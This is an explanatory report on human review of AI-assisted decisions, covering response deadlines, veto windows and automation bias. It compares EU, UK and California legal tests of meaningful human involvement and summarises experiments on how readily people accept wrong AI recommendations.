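# Human review of AI-assisted decisions: response deadlines, unanswered requests and automation bias

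## What human review is and when it can take place

In human review, a person examines a decision that an AI system has proposed or made, and has the power to change it. Banks use it for loan applications, hospitals for scans, employers for job applications and public authorities for benefit claims. Some of these systems use machine learning and others follow fixed rules, but the reviewer's job is much the same.

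Regulators more often use the broader term human oversight. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, defines it as the active involvement of at least one person in monitoring a system, evaluating its decisions and intervening if necessary. The safety driver in a self-driving test car provides oversight in this sense by watching the road and taking over if something goes wrong, but nobody sends her a case and waits for her answer. Human review begins with a request about one particular decision, so an organisation can settle in advance which requests go to a person, how long that person has to answer, and what happens if no answer comes.

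Human reviewers must, by definition, have the power to change the decision, but organisations sometimes don't give it to them. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an External Advisory Group, but the EDPS points out that the group had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The group could only give advice, so its role fell short of review.

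### The life of a review request

Suppose a benefits office runs a system that compares the earnings claimants declare with the earnings their employers report. On Monday morning the system finds a claimant who declared €400 for last month while her employer reported €1,400, and it proposes to stop the payment due to her on Friday. The proposal is wrong because the system has no field for back pay. The extra €1,000 is back pay for work she did last year, as the payslip in her file shows, and under the office's rules it does not count against this month.

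The system raises a request, which is a record of the proposed action, the reason for it and the evidence behind it. The request joins a queue. When a caseworker opens and reads it, she can approve the stop, change it (say, to a smaller payment while the office makes enquiries) or reject it. If nobody answers in time, the request expires. Finally, the office's payment software either carries out the stop or does not.

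The response window is the time between the request for review and the moment the system stops waiting for an answer. The caseworker may have much less time than this to consider the case. For example, if the window is 48 hours and the system raises the request at nine on Monday, the window closes at nine on Wednesday. A caseworker who is ill on Monday and finds sixty other requests ahead of this one on Tuesday might not open it until ten to nine on Wednesday. She then has ten minutes left of the two days that the office's procedure gives her.

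A reviewer's decision also has to reach the system in time to take effect. If the caseworker rejects the stop on Thursday evening but the payment software receives the rejection after Friday's payments have run, the claimant goes unpaid even though the caseworker decided correctly. If nobody answers before the response window closes, the system applies its default on silence, which determines whether the claimant is paid. Somebody may have chosen that default with care, or it may simply follow from how a programmer wrote the software.

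### Before the action, against a deadline, or afterwards

An office can have a caseworker review an AI-assisted decision at three points. Under prior approval, the proposed action waits until the caseworker approves it. Under a veto window, the action goes ahead at a set time unless the caseworker stops it first. In after-the-fact review, the caseworker examines the decision once it has taken effect.

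| Timing | Caseworker agrees with the stop | Caseworker rejects the stop | Nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | No payment on Friday | Payment on Friday | Payment on Friday, if the office treats silence as non-approval |
| Veto window | No payment on Friday | Payment on Friday | No payment on Friday |
| After-the-fact review | The stop stands | Payment arrives late, as arrears | The stop stands |

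Prior approval and a veto window give different results only when the caseworker is absent, overloaded or slow to answer requests. An office that tests its process with attentive staff in a quiet week will therefore see no difference between them.

The distinction between prior approval and a veto window appears in a ten-level scale of automation that runs from human control to full computer autonomy. The scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of how people control undersea vehicles from a distance and how the work changes with the degree of automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) restates the scale in its best-known wording. At level 5, prior approval, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, the veto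 window, the computer allows the human a restricted time to veto before it acts automatically. If the human does not respond, the computer takes no action at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

After-the-fact review matches these levels less closely. At level 7 the computer acts and then always informs the human, and at level 8 it informs her only if she asks. Neither level includes the power to undo the action. An office that sends its caseworkers a weekly list of payments the computer has stopped is therefore at level 7, but it has no review unless the caseworkers can also restore a payment.

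*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) criticises the scale as "mind-limiting" because it has a single dimension, on which more automation always means less human control. The paper instead treats automation and human control as separate quantities, so that a design can aim for a high level of both. Parasuraman and colleagues, including Sheridan, had already divided automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing it. In the benefits office, the system has collected the earnings records, compared them and picked a response by the time the request reaches the caseworker. Prior approval holds back only the fourth stage. The caseworker makes the final decision, but on a question the system has framed and from evidence it has selected, which a label such as "level 5" doesn't show. The two levels are still useful for the narrower matter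 of timing, because they show who has to act for the payment to stop.

The EDPS considers human involvement most consequential before the output takes effect, because a person can still prevent the harm. It gives the example of a system that picks out people for arrest and search. Officers may release a suspect once a human has assessed the case, but by then the arrest has taken place. The benefits claimant faces a milder version of this problem. She will eventually receive her arrears, but they will not undo a missed rent payment or the fee her bank charged for it. Review after the fact does give the caseworker time to write to the employer and wait for a reply, because no payment date is approaching. Where the office can fully reverse an action with little harm to the claimant, that extra time may be worth more than an early review.

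### Automation bias and rubber-stamping

All of this assumes that the caseworker will notice the back pay when she opens the request, but she may not. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, defines it in nearly the same way. The idea comes from research on older automation, in aviation and in monitoring tasks, but the report also cites evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions such as medical diagnosis. Its strength and duration appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

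Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is following wrong advice. For example, the caseworker sees the system's note of €1,000 in undeclared earnings and approves the stop, even though the payslip in front of her says "back pay". An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose the same file shows that the office has been underpaying this claimant's housing supplement since the spring. The system looks only for overpayments, so it raises no request about the supplement, and the caseworker, who has come to rely on it to list everything that could be wrong, closes the file without noticing the underpayment.

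Errors of omission are harder for an office to catch by choosing when to review decisions. Prior approval and veto windows both start from an action the system has proposed, and in these cases it has proposed none. After-the-fact review can catch such errors, but only if the office also checks some of the files in which the system took no action.

Rubber-stamping is approving a system's output without examining the case. Wagner, in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for arrangements that include people as little more than a rubber-stamping mechanism. In testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, available on openparliament.ca, a witness used the same term and described a process that looks automated except for three to five seconds in which somebody looks it over. The witness also claimed that organisations add those seconds to get around legal rules on automated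 decisions. The figure is an illustration, not a measurement, and some cases are clear in five seconds, though a payslip takes longer to check.

Automation bias and rubber-stamping overlap, but one can occur without the other. A caseworker can read every page and still defer to the system, which is bias without rubber-stamping. Rubber-stamping can also happen without bias. Australia's Robodebt scheme, one of the cases the EDPS describes, ran from 2016 to 2019. It matched tax office income data against the income that welfare recipients had reported, and a discrepancy often led to a debt notice. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but investigations found that many processed them without proper review, under internal policies and performance targets that put the volume of notices ahead of their accuracy. Staff working under those targets could rubber-stamp notices whether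 or not they trusted the data matching.

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person got. Advisers had the authority to override the category, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Teaching advisers about automation bias would have done little for those whose managers prohibited overrides.

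### Why timing and attention belong together

The timing of review affects how much damage these habits can do. Under a veto window, the stop goes ahead unless the caseworker acts, and automation bias makes her less likely to act. Prior approval partly counters that bias, because the claimant keeps her money unless someone approves the stop. But approval takes one click, and a caseworker with sixty requests in her queue can approve them all without reading them. Prior approval therefore protects the claimant much less from careless approvals than from unanswered requests.

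The length of the window also matters because some checks take longer than others. The EDPS observes that a person needs less time to confirm that an image shows somebody driving than to judge whether it shows an offence. In the benefits case, confirming that the employer reported €1,400 takes a few seconds, but deciding whether the payment should stop means reading the payslip and perhaps ringing the employer. A caseworker with ten minutes left is likely to confirm the figure and treat that as enough to decide the payment. The EDPS also cites Cummings, who wrote in a 2017 paper that time pressure can make automation bias worse. That work concerned aviation and similar settings, so it may apply less to an office with a two-day deadline, though the difference is perhaps smaller for someone who opens the request in its last ten minutes.

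The EDPS takes four of the usual conditions for good oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024): the reviewer needs a means of intervening, the relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS separately adds time, which the organisation has to provide. A caseworker can have a button to intervene, the payslip and her manager's support, and want to be fair, but still approve the stop because the review window is about to close.

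Reviewing the decision later gives the reviewer more time to find the back pay, but it also makes disagreeing harder. Once the payment has stopped, a reviewer who agrees can leave the file alone, while one who disagrees has to reopen it, arrange arrears and record the office's mistake. This gives the reviewer more reason not to look for the back pay. One of the experiments that Bengio and colleagues review found that people correct AI suggestions less often when the correction takes extra effort.

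Requests that nobody answers still end with the claimant either paid or unpaid. Under a veto window, they are also hard to tell apart from real agreement, because a caseworker who reads the file, agrees with the stop and does nothing leaves the same record as one who never opened it. An office can partly fix this by asking caseworkers to record agreement as well as objection, or at least by logging when somebody opened each request.

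## What the law counts as human review

European data protection law restricts solely automated decisions, meaning decisions taken without meaningful human involvement. If the caseworker approves all sixty requests in her queue on Wednesday morning without opening any payslips, the benefits office can show a human approval for every stopped payment. The law may still treat those decisions as solely automated, because she added nothing meaningful to what the system proposed. Whether a planned review step satisfies the law therefore depends mostly on what the reviewer will do in each case, and on whether she does it before the decision takes effect.

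### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts these decisions. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), the article applies only when an organisation takes a decision about someone, relies solely on automated processing to take it, and thereby affects the person legally or in a "similarly significant" way. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect, so stopping a claimant's payment very probably does too. Whether Article 22 applies to the benefits office's decisions therefore depends mainly on whether they are based solely on automated processing.

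The EU's data protection authorities interpreted that word in guidelines published in 2017. Human involvement has to be meaningful, so a decision still falls under Article 22 if the reviewer approves every output without examining it. The authorities also read the article as a prohibition, which would mean that the office breaks the law by making a forbidden automated decision even if the claimant never objects.

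An organisation may take a solely automated decision despite the prohibition if the decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records.

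A benefits office can therefore comply either by making sure that a caseworker really examines each stop, or by accepting that the stops are automated and finding a law that authorises them. An office is at risk if its caseworkers don't really examine the stops but it believes they take the decisions, and so has never checked whether an exception applies.

A recent case against Uber illustrates what can happen when no human reviews a decision. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber automatically suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and closed them permanently if the low ratings persisted. After 171 French drivers complained, the Dutch regulator fined Uber for these decisions and for telling drivers too little about them. Uber has appealed. According to Nairametrics'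 *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026), the company says that it ended the practices in 2021 and 2022 and that its current policies include human review. Because the regulator found the decisions fully automated, the case offers little guidance on how much review would have been enough.

### When a score is already the decision

The EU Court of Justice came closer to that question in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely a person is to repay a debt and sells this score to banks, which decide whether to lend. A woman whose bank had refused her a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision.

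The court held that the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would leave a gap in the applicant's protection, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the bank could say it did not know how the score worked. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, read the judgment broadly to mean that a decision can count as automated even if the person responsible for it has both the formal and the substantive power to decide otherwise, as long as the earlier automated output was decisive. On this reading, the power to override is necessary but not sufficient for human review. A caseworker who may reject any stop, but in practice follows the system every time because it flagged the case, would be in much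 the same position as the bank.

The judgment applies less directly when one office both runs the system and stops the payment. SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, and the gap that worried the court is smaller within a single office. If the office bought its flags from an outside firm, the comparison would be closer, and the firm itself might be taking Article 22 decisions. The court also set no percentage above which reliance becomes "strong". A high rate of agreement doesn't prove strong reliance, since a careful caseworker will usually agree with an accurate system. The office needs other evidence that she weighed the case herself, such as a short note in the file on what she checked.

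### The proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new text would have replaced the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of circumstances in which organisations may take them. It would also have let an organisation rely on the contract exception even if a person could have taken the decision.

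The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, appear to have rejected this. In March 2026 the digital rights group EDRi reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the Council's first compromise text seemed to drop the changes to Article 22. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The summary in the Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists several amendments to the GDPR, on matters such as pseudonymised data and scientific research, but none to Article 22. This suggests the governments dropped the changes, though the summary may not cover every amendment.

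Negotiations with the European Parliament begin only once its members have their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Article 22 applies as it stands until the two sides agree on a final text. Even the Commission's version would have kept the word "solely", so an office would still have had to ask whether its caseworkers' involvement was meaningful.

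### The British test

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU. On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 of that version. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Parliament has put into statute a condition that EU law leaves to guidelines and courts.

A British organisation that fails the test faces milder consequences than one in the EU. It may generally automate significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The main restriction is on the use of sensitive data. For example, a British benefits office that stopped disability payments on the basis of health records, with only token review, would need either the claimant's explicit consent or a substantial public interest together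 with a contract or legal authority.

The British regulator explains what "meaningful" requires. It was the Information Commissioner's Office until it became the Information Commission on 30 September 2026, a change the ICO (2026) announced under the initials it still uses. In draft guidance from March, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making), the regulator lists five things a reviewer should do or have:

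- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as human involvement. The organisation should keep a record of how the reviewer took part.

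A person must be involved before the organisation applies the decision. Prior approval can meet this test if the caseworker examines the file. After-the-fact review can't, however thorough, though it may still help the office meet its duty to let claimants contest a decision. Under a veto window, the answer depends on what the caseworker did in each case. A person was involved if she read the file and chose to let the stop proceed, but the stop was solely automated if she never opened the request.

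On a narrow reading of the fifth criterion, a caseworker in the back-pay case has taken into account the data behind the decision if she checks only the declared and reported earnings. Both figures are correct, and the mistake appears only when she looks at the payslip, which the system never used. The ICO describes its criteria as non-exhaustive, so an office would be unwise to rely on the narrow reading, but the draft could be clearer.

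An office might also argue that its system takes no decisions. The ICO accepts that software is not deciding anything when it only applies a rule set by a person, such as a shop's advance choice of which payment cards to accept. It contrasts this with a lettings platform that analyses someone's rental history and behaviour to judge whether they may rent a property. When a system finds a mismatch between two earnings figures, the check itself resembles the shop's rule, but the proposal to stop the payment seems closer to the lettings platform because it rests on a conclusion that the claimant has hidden income.

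All of this is still draft guidance. The ICO's consultation ran from 31 March to 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the final version would follow in the summer. The ICO's online advertising report *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still lists delivering its "forthcoming" guidance on AI and automated decisions as a next step. A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is expected in 2027 at the earliest.

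The details may change, but the central idea probably won't, because the ICO has held it for years. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the ICO warned that decisions might effectively be solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs.

### One manager, two kinds of decision

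The ICO has applied its test most fully to recruitment. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, it spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and published its report alongside the draft guidance. Most used tools that score an applicant's "fit" from written answers or skills tests. These employers told the ICO that the tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores on a dashboard and chose who went through.

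The report's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* rejects that description for many of them. The ICO often saw evidence that managers with many applications were unlikely to look at lower-scoring candidates' scores or answers.

The ICO's case study concerns a tool that marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can see every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that she has rubber-stamped the red rejections, which makes them solely automated decisions.

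The case is instructive because nearly everything about the review step is in order. The manager has the authority to advance a red candidate, the evidence is on her screen, and she has had the right training. She even reviews some of the candidates properly. But the law applies to each decision separately, so her review of a green candidate does not count as review of a red one.

For the same reason, average review times can hide the problem. If the manager spends six minutes on each of 50 green candidates and three seconds on each of 250 red ones, she averages just over a minute per applicant. An employer might find that figure reassuring, although five out of six applicants got three seconds.

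Some employers will object, fairly, that a weak application doesn't need six minutes. An experienced recruiter can see almost at once that an applicant for a driving job has no licence. The ICO partly allows for this by acknowledging that employers may use algorithms to filter on specific criteria fixed in advance. An employer who requires drivers to have a licence has made that decision herself. A red score is different because the tool produced it by weighing up the candidate's answers, and the manager can't judge from the colour whether it weighed them soundly.

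The ICO describes a recruiter who uses a ranking tool but goes through every candidate's score, profile and answers, can consult other material such as CVs, and then decides whether to progress or reject each one. This counts as meaningful involvement. It takes much longer than relying on the ranking, and the ICO acknowledges that employers buy these tools to reduce human work. It says they can either review every candidate properly or accept that some decisions are automated, which means they must apply the legal safeguards.

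The report is better evidence of how reviews go wrong than of how often they do. It covers only thirty employers, and the ICO concludes only that "many" are "likely" to be relying on solely automated decisions. The report also cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and talent professionals in which 37% said they had automated rejections entirely, but that figure comes from a company that sells background checks.

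The same could easily happen at the benefits office. If its caseworkers examine decisions to stop payments above €1,000 but approve the smaller ones without examining them, the claimants with smaller payments have had solely automated decisions, even though the same staff handled both.

### What the AI Act adds

The GDPR and its British counterpart protect the person whose data an organisation uses. The EU's AI Act works more like a product safety law. It places duties on the company that develops an AI system (the provider) and the organisation that uses it (the deployer). Its human oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in recruitment and in access to essential services such as public benefits.

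Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Among other things, they must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output, and disregard or override that output. Under Article 14(4)(b), the provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, this appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

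A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watch list. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where applying it would be disproportionate. This is the Act's most concrete requirement for reviewers, but two people who see the same high match score may well make the same mistake.

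Meaningful human involvement takes a decision out of Article 22 of the GDPR, but a system classed as high-risk under the EU AI Act stays in that class. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines state explicitly that adding a reviewer doesn't change the classification, because it doesn't change what the system is for. Article 22 could also cover decisions made by a benefits system that only follows fixed rules, even though such a system might not meet the Act's definition of AI.

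These duties do not apply yet. The EU has postponed the deadline for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and public services from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The deadline for AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices, has been moved to 2 August 2028.

In the meantime, European standards bodies are writing a technical standard on human oversight. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry in the German standards institute's catalogue, lists the September 2026 edition as a draft, prEN 18229-3. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for any sector, and is written mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A benefits office that buys its system could use the standard to question its supplier, but the standard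 is unlikely to specify how many cases a caseworker can handle in a day.

### Awareness of bias and designs that reduce it

Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism of Article 14(4)(b) is that awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy for it. A provider could treat a paragraph in the manual as enough to comply, or a notice on the screen telling the caseworker that people tend to trust computers too much. She may believe the notice and still have only ten minutes for the file. Other measures, such as giving her fewer cases, can reduce the bias without making her more aware of it, but the Act's wording doesn't require them.

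They also argue that the duty should not fall on the provider alone. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, staffing, training and accountability, which also affect automation bias. The Act's provisions on deployers never mention the bias by name.

Enforcement would be hard too. One wrong approval doesn't prove automation bias, since the caseworker might have made the same mistake unaided. In many fields it is also unclear which approvals were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow a hiring example in which a provider promises that women's selection rate will be at least 80% of men's. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system picks three women and four men. The women's rate is 30% and the men's is 40%, so the ratio is 75% and the system misses the target. The employer's reviewer may still look at the seven people chosen and judge the selection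 fair. There is no known correct selection to compare with hers, so it is hard to tell whether she is deferring to the system or using her own judgment. The benefits case is easier in this respect, because the payslip shows that stopping the benefits was a mistake.

Article 14 of the Act requires oversight to be effective, so Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning which changes nobody's behaviour fails the legal standard. They also think the deployer's duty to provide competence, training and support can plausibly be read to cover automation bias. It is not yet clear whether courts will accept both readings, but if they do, the Act requires much more than its wording suggests.

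There are also reasons not to write particular designs into the law. Researchers still disagree about what causes automation bias in people who oversee AI and what reduces it, and a measure that works in one setting may do harm in another. People sometimes show the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, and distrust a system more accurate than they are. A screen full of warnings could lead caseworkers to reject correct decisions to stop payments, leaving claimants with overpayments they later have to return. Laux and Ruschemeier would therefore put the detail into technical standards that refer to the current state of research, which standards bodies can revise more easily than legislators can amend the Act.

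This seems to me a good answer on interface design but a poor one on workload. Even without settling the psychology of automation bias, we know that a caseworker cannot read sixty files in one morning, and the Act could have required deployers to give reviewers enough time.

Complying with the AI Act doesn't settle whether a decision is automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that, after SCHUFA, a decision may still be automated even if the provider has enabled awareness of automation bias and the deployer has appointed trained staff with authority. The Act's duties concern the system and the people assigned to it, while the court looked at how the whole decision was made. An office in the EU therefore has to check its compliance with both laws.

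### California's definition

California's privacy regulations define human involvement. The state's privacy regulator finalised its rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025, and the duties apply from 1 January 2027, as Rijo notes. They cover businesses that use such technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing. A public benefits office would fall outside them.

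The regulations count human involvement only if the person deciding meets three conditions. She must know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision. She must review and analyse that output together with any other information relevant to the decision. She must also have the authority to make or change the decision based on her analysis. If any of these conditions is not met, the technology has in effect replaced her, and the business owes people notice, an explanation on request and, with some exceptions, a way to opt out.

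The second condition requires a reviewer to look at relevant information beyond the output, which in the benefits example would include the payslip. It is more precise on this point than its European equivalents, and the ICO's draft is vague about it. The manager who glances at red candidates would also fail this condition, because she analyses neither the score nor the answers behind it.

### The conditions compared

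None of these regimes sets a minimum time for review, so an organisation can't comply simply by giving each case two minutes. The time taken can still be used as evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could check the time stamps on decisions for signs of inattention. An approval three seconds after the file opened would be hard to defend under any test that requires the reviewer to consider the evidence.

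| Regime | What it requires of the review | If the review falls short | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 (in force) | Meaningful involvement; after SCHUFA, an earlier automated score must not be decisive | The decision is unlawful unless an exception applies | None |
| UK GDPR Article 22A (in force), with the ICO's draft guidance | Real influence before the decision applies; authority, discretion and competence to alter it; in every case | The organisation must apply safeguards; tighter limits for sensitive data | None |
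| AI Act Articles 14 and 26(2) (from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028) | A system people can effectively oversee; awareness of automation bias; reviewers with competence, training, authority and support | The provider or deployer breaches the Act | None |
| AI Act Article 14(5), remote biometric identification (from 2 December 2027) | Separate confirmation by at least two competent people, with exceptions | The deployer may not act on the match | None |
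| California's privacy regulations (from 1 January 2027) | Understanding of the output; analysis of it and other relevant information; authority to change the decision | The business owes notice, explanation and, with exceptions, an opt-out | None |

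## Why reviewers accept wrong recommendations

Every legal test of human review depends on whether the reviewer really examined the case. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that people do not always review AI output effectively and consistently. Researchers have studied this problem since long before today's AI.

Research on automation bias began with aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave people tasks in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some without one. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to report, and followed its advice even when other instruments contradicted it. In 2012, Goddard and others reviewed research on the same problem among clinicians who use computer systems for advice.

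The cockpit experiments compared people who had a computer's advice with people who had none. Many recent experiments make other comparisons, such as good advice with bad advice, or a machine's advice with a colleague's. The difference affects how the results can be used, because reviewers can make the same mistake without advice. If the caseworker in the benefits office approves the wrongful stop, she may have deferred to the system, or she might have missed the back pay anyway. The claimant goes unpaid in both cases, but the system influenced the decision only in the first.

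### When the advice is wrong

The largest effects appear in experiments that compare people's answers when the advice is right with their answers when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment of this kind by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had simulated it. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that the system would seem credible, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

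| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would see no reason to prefer an experienced reader. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got over half of the images wrong.

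These falls combine the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from correct ones. A radiologist working alone would probably score between the two columns, so the harm from wrong suggestions is likely to be smaller than the falls in the table.

The same caution applies to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial with a language model. It ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025 with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual medical sources. Half of the physicians received recommendations without errors, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Using the recommendations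 was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups used them.

Three doctors then scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing who had received which advice. The physicians with sound advice averaged 84.9% and those with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

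The averages cover all six cases, although both groups received sound advice on three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three was about twice the average gap. However, the trial was small, the patients were fictitious, and the researchers deliberately made half of the advice wrong for one group. Both groups had taken the training, so the trial couldn't test whether it helped. But physicians were still vulnerable to bad advice after 20 hours of it, which gives some support to Laux and Ruschemeier's doubts about awareness as a remedy.

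An experiment with 223 health professionals included the missing baseline, their accuracy without AI advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable, while incorrect advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline. The tenfold figure is probably an odds ratio, since a probability can only rise tenfold if it starts at 10% or less. The harm from incorrect advice matters more here because it means some professionals who would have reached the right answer alone gave it up when the system disagreed.

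### A machine's mistake and a colleague's

People might defer to any advice, whether it comes from a machine or a person. To test whether the source matters, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, showed teachers the same wrong grade under different labels.

The researchers recruited 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise from her own subject, with a grade of 5 out of 10 and a list marking each of its five answers as correct or incorrect. Some teachers were told that a colleague had given the grade, and others that an algorithmic grading system had. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the work deserved an 8, while in the lenient version only one was correct, so it deserved a 2.

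Each teacher then entered the grade she thought the work deserved, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair grade. A teacher who kept the 5 would be three points off in either version.

| Version | Grade shown | Fair grade | Average gap, "colleague" label | Average gap, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 5 | 8 | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Lenient | 5 | 2 | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

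When the grade was too harsh, teachers corrected less of the error if they thought the grade came from AI rather than a colleague. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subject and county, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22% of the error that remained under the "colleague" label. The raw averages in the table differ by less, about 14%. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference.

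The size of the gap under the "colleague" label seems at least as important as the 22% that the researchers emphasise. Under that label, teachers in the harsh version still ended up 1.4 points from the fair grade on average, even though they had a list of which answers were right. The AI label added only 0.2 or 0.3 points. Most of the error would therefore have been there without any AI, and a benefits office that replaced its system with a junior colleague who drafted the decisions might not catch many more mistakes. But nobody graded the work without a suggested grade, so some of the gap may reflect teachers' own views on how to mark it.

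The result for harsh grades is worrying for the benefits office, because a proposal to stop a payment is harsh too. If caseworkers behave like the teachers, they will defer to the system most readily when its mistakes hurt the claimant. But this is a lot to infer from one grading exercise in one country. A caseworker who knows that the claimant may miss a rent payment could also be more careful than a teacher grading an imaginary student.

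The AI label's effect on harsh grades appeared strongest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or were confident with technology. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou calls the finding about younger, highly educated and confident teachers "counterintuitive and concerning". The paper presents these differences more cautiously, because the confidence intervals for some of the groups overlap. An employer who chose older reviewers on this evidence would be relying on a difference that may not exist.

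### When a correction takes work

In the benefits office, the caseworker can approve a stop with one click, but to change it she has to work out and enter a different amount. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether this sort of extra work affects how people review an AI's suggestions.

The researchers asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, one at a time, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. Some workers, chosen at random, also had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect.

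The workers who had to type a value made fewer corrections, so they let more wrong figures through, as the researchers had predicted, but also rejected fewer correct ones. These effects roughly cancelled out, with accuracy at 68% with the extra step and 66% without it. When the researchers controlled for other differences between workers, they found no effect on accuracy.

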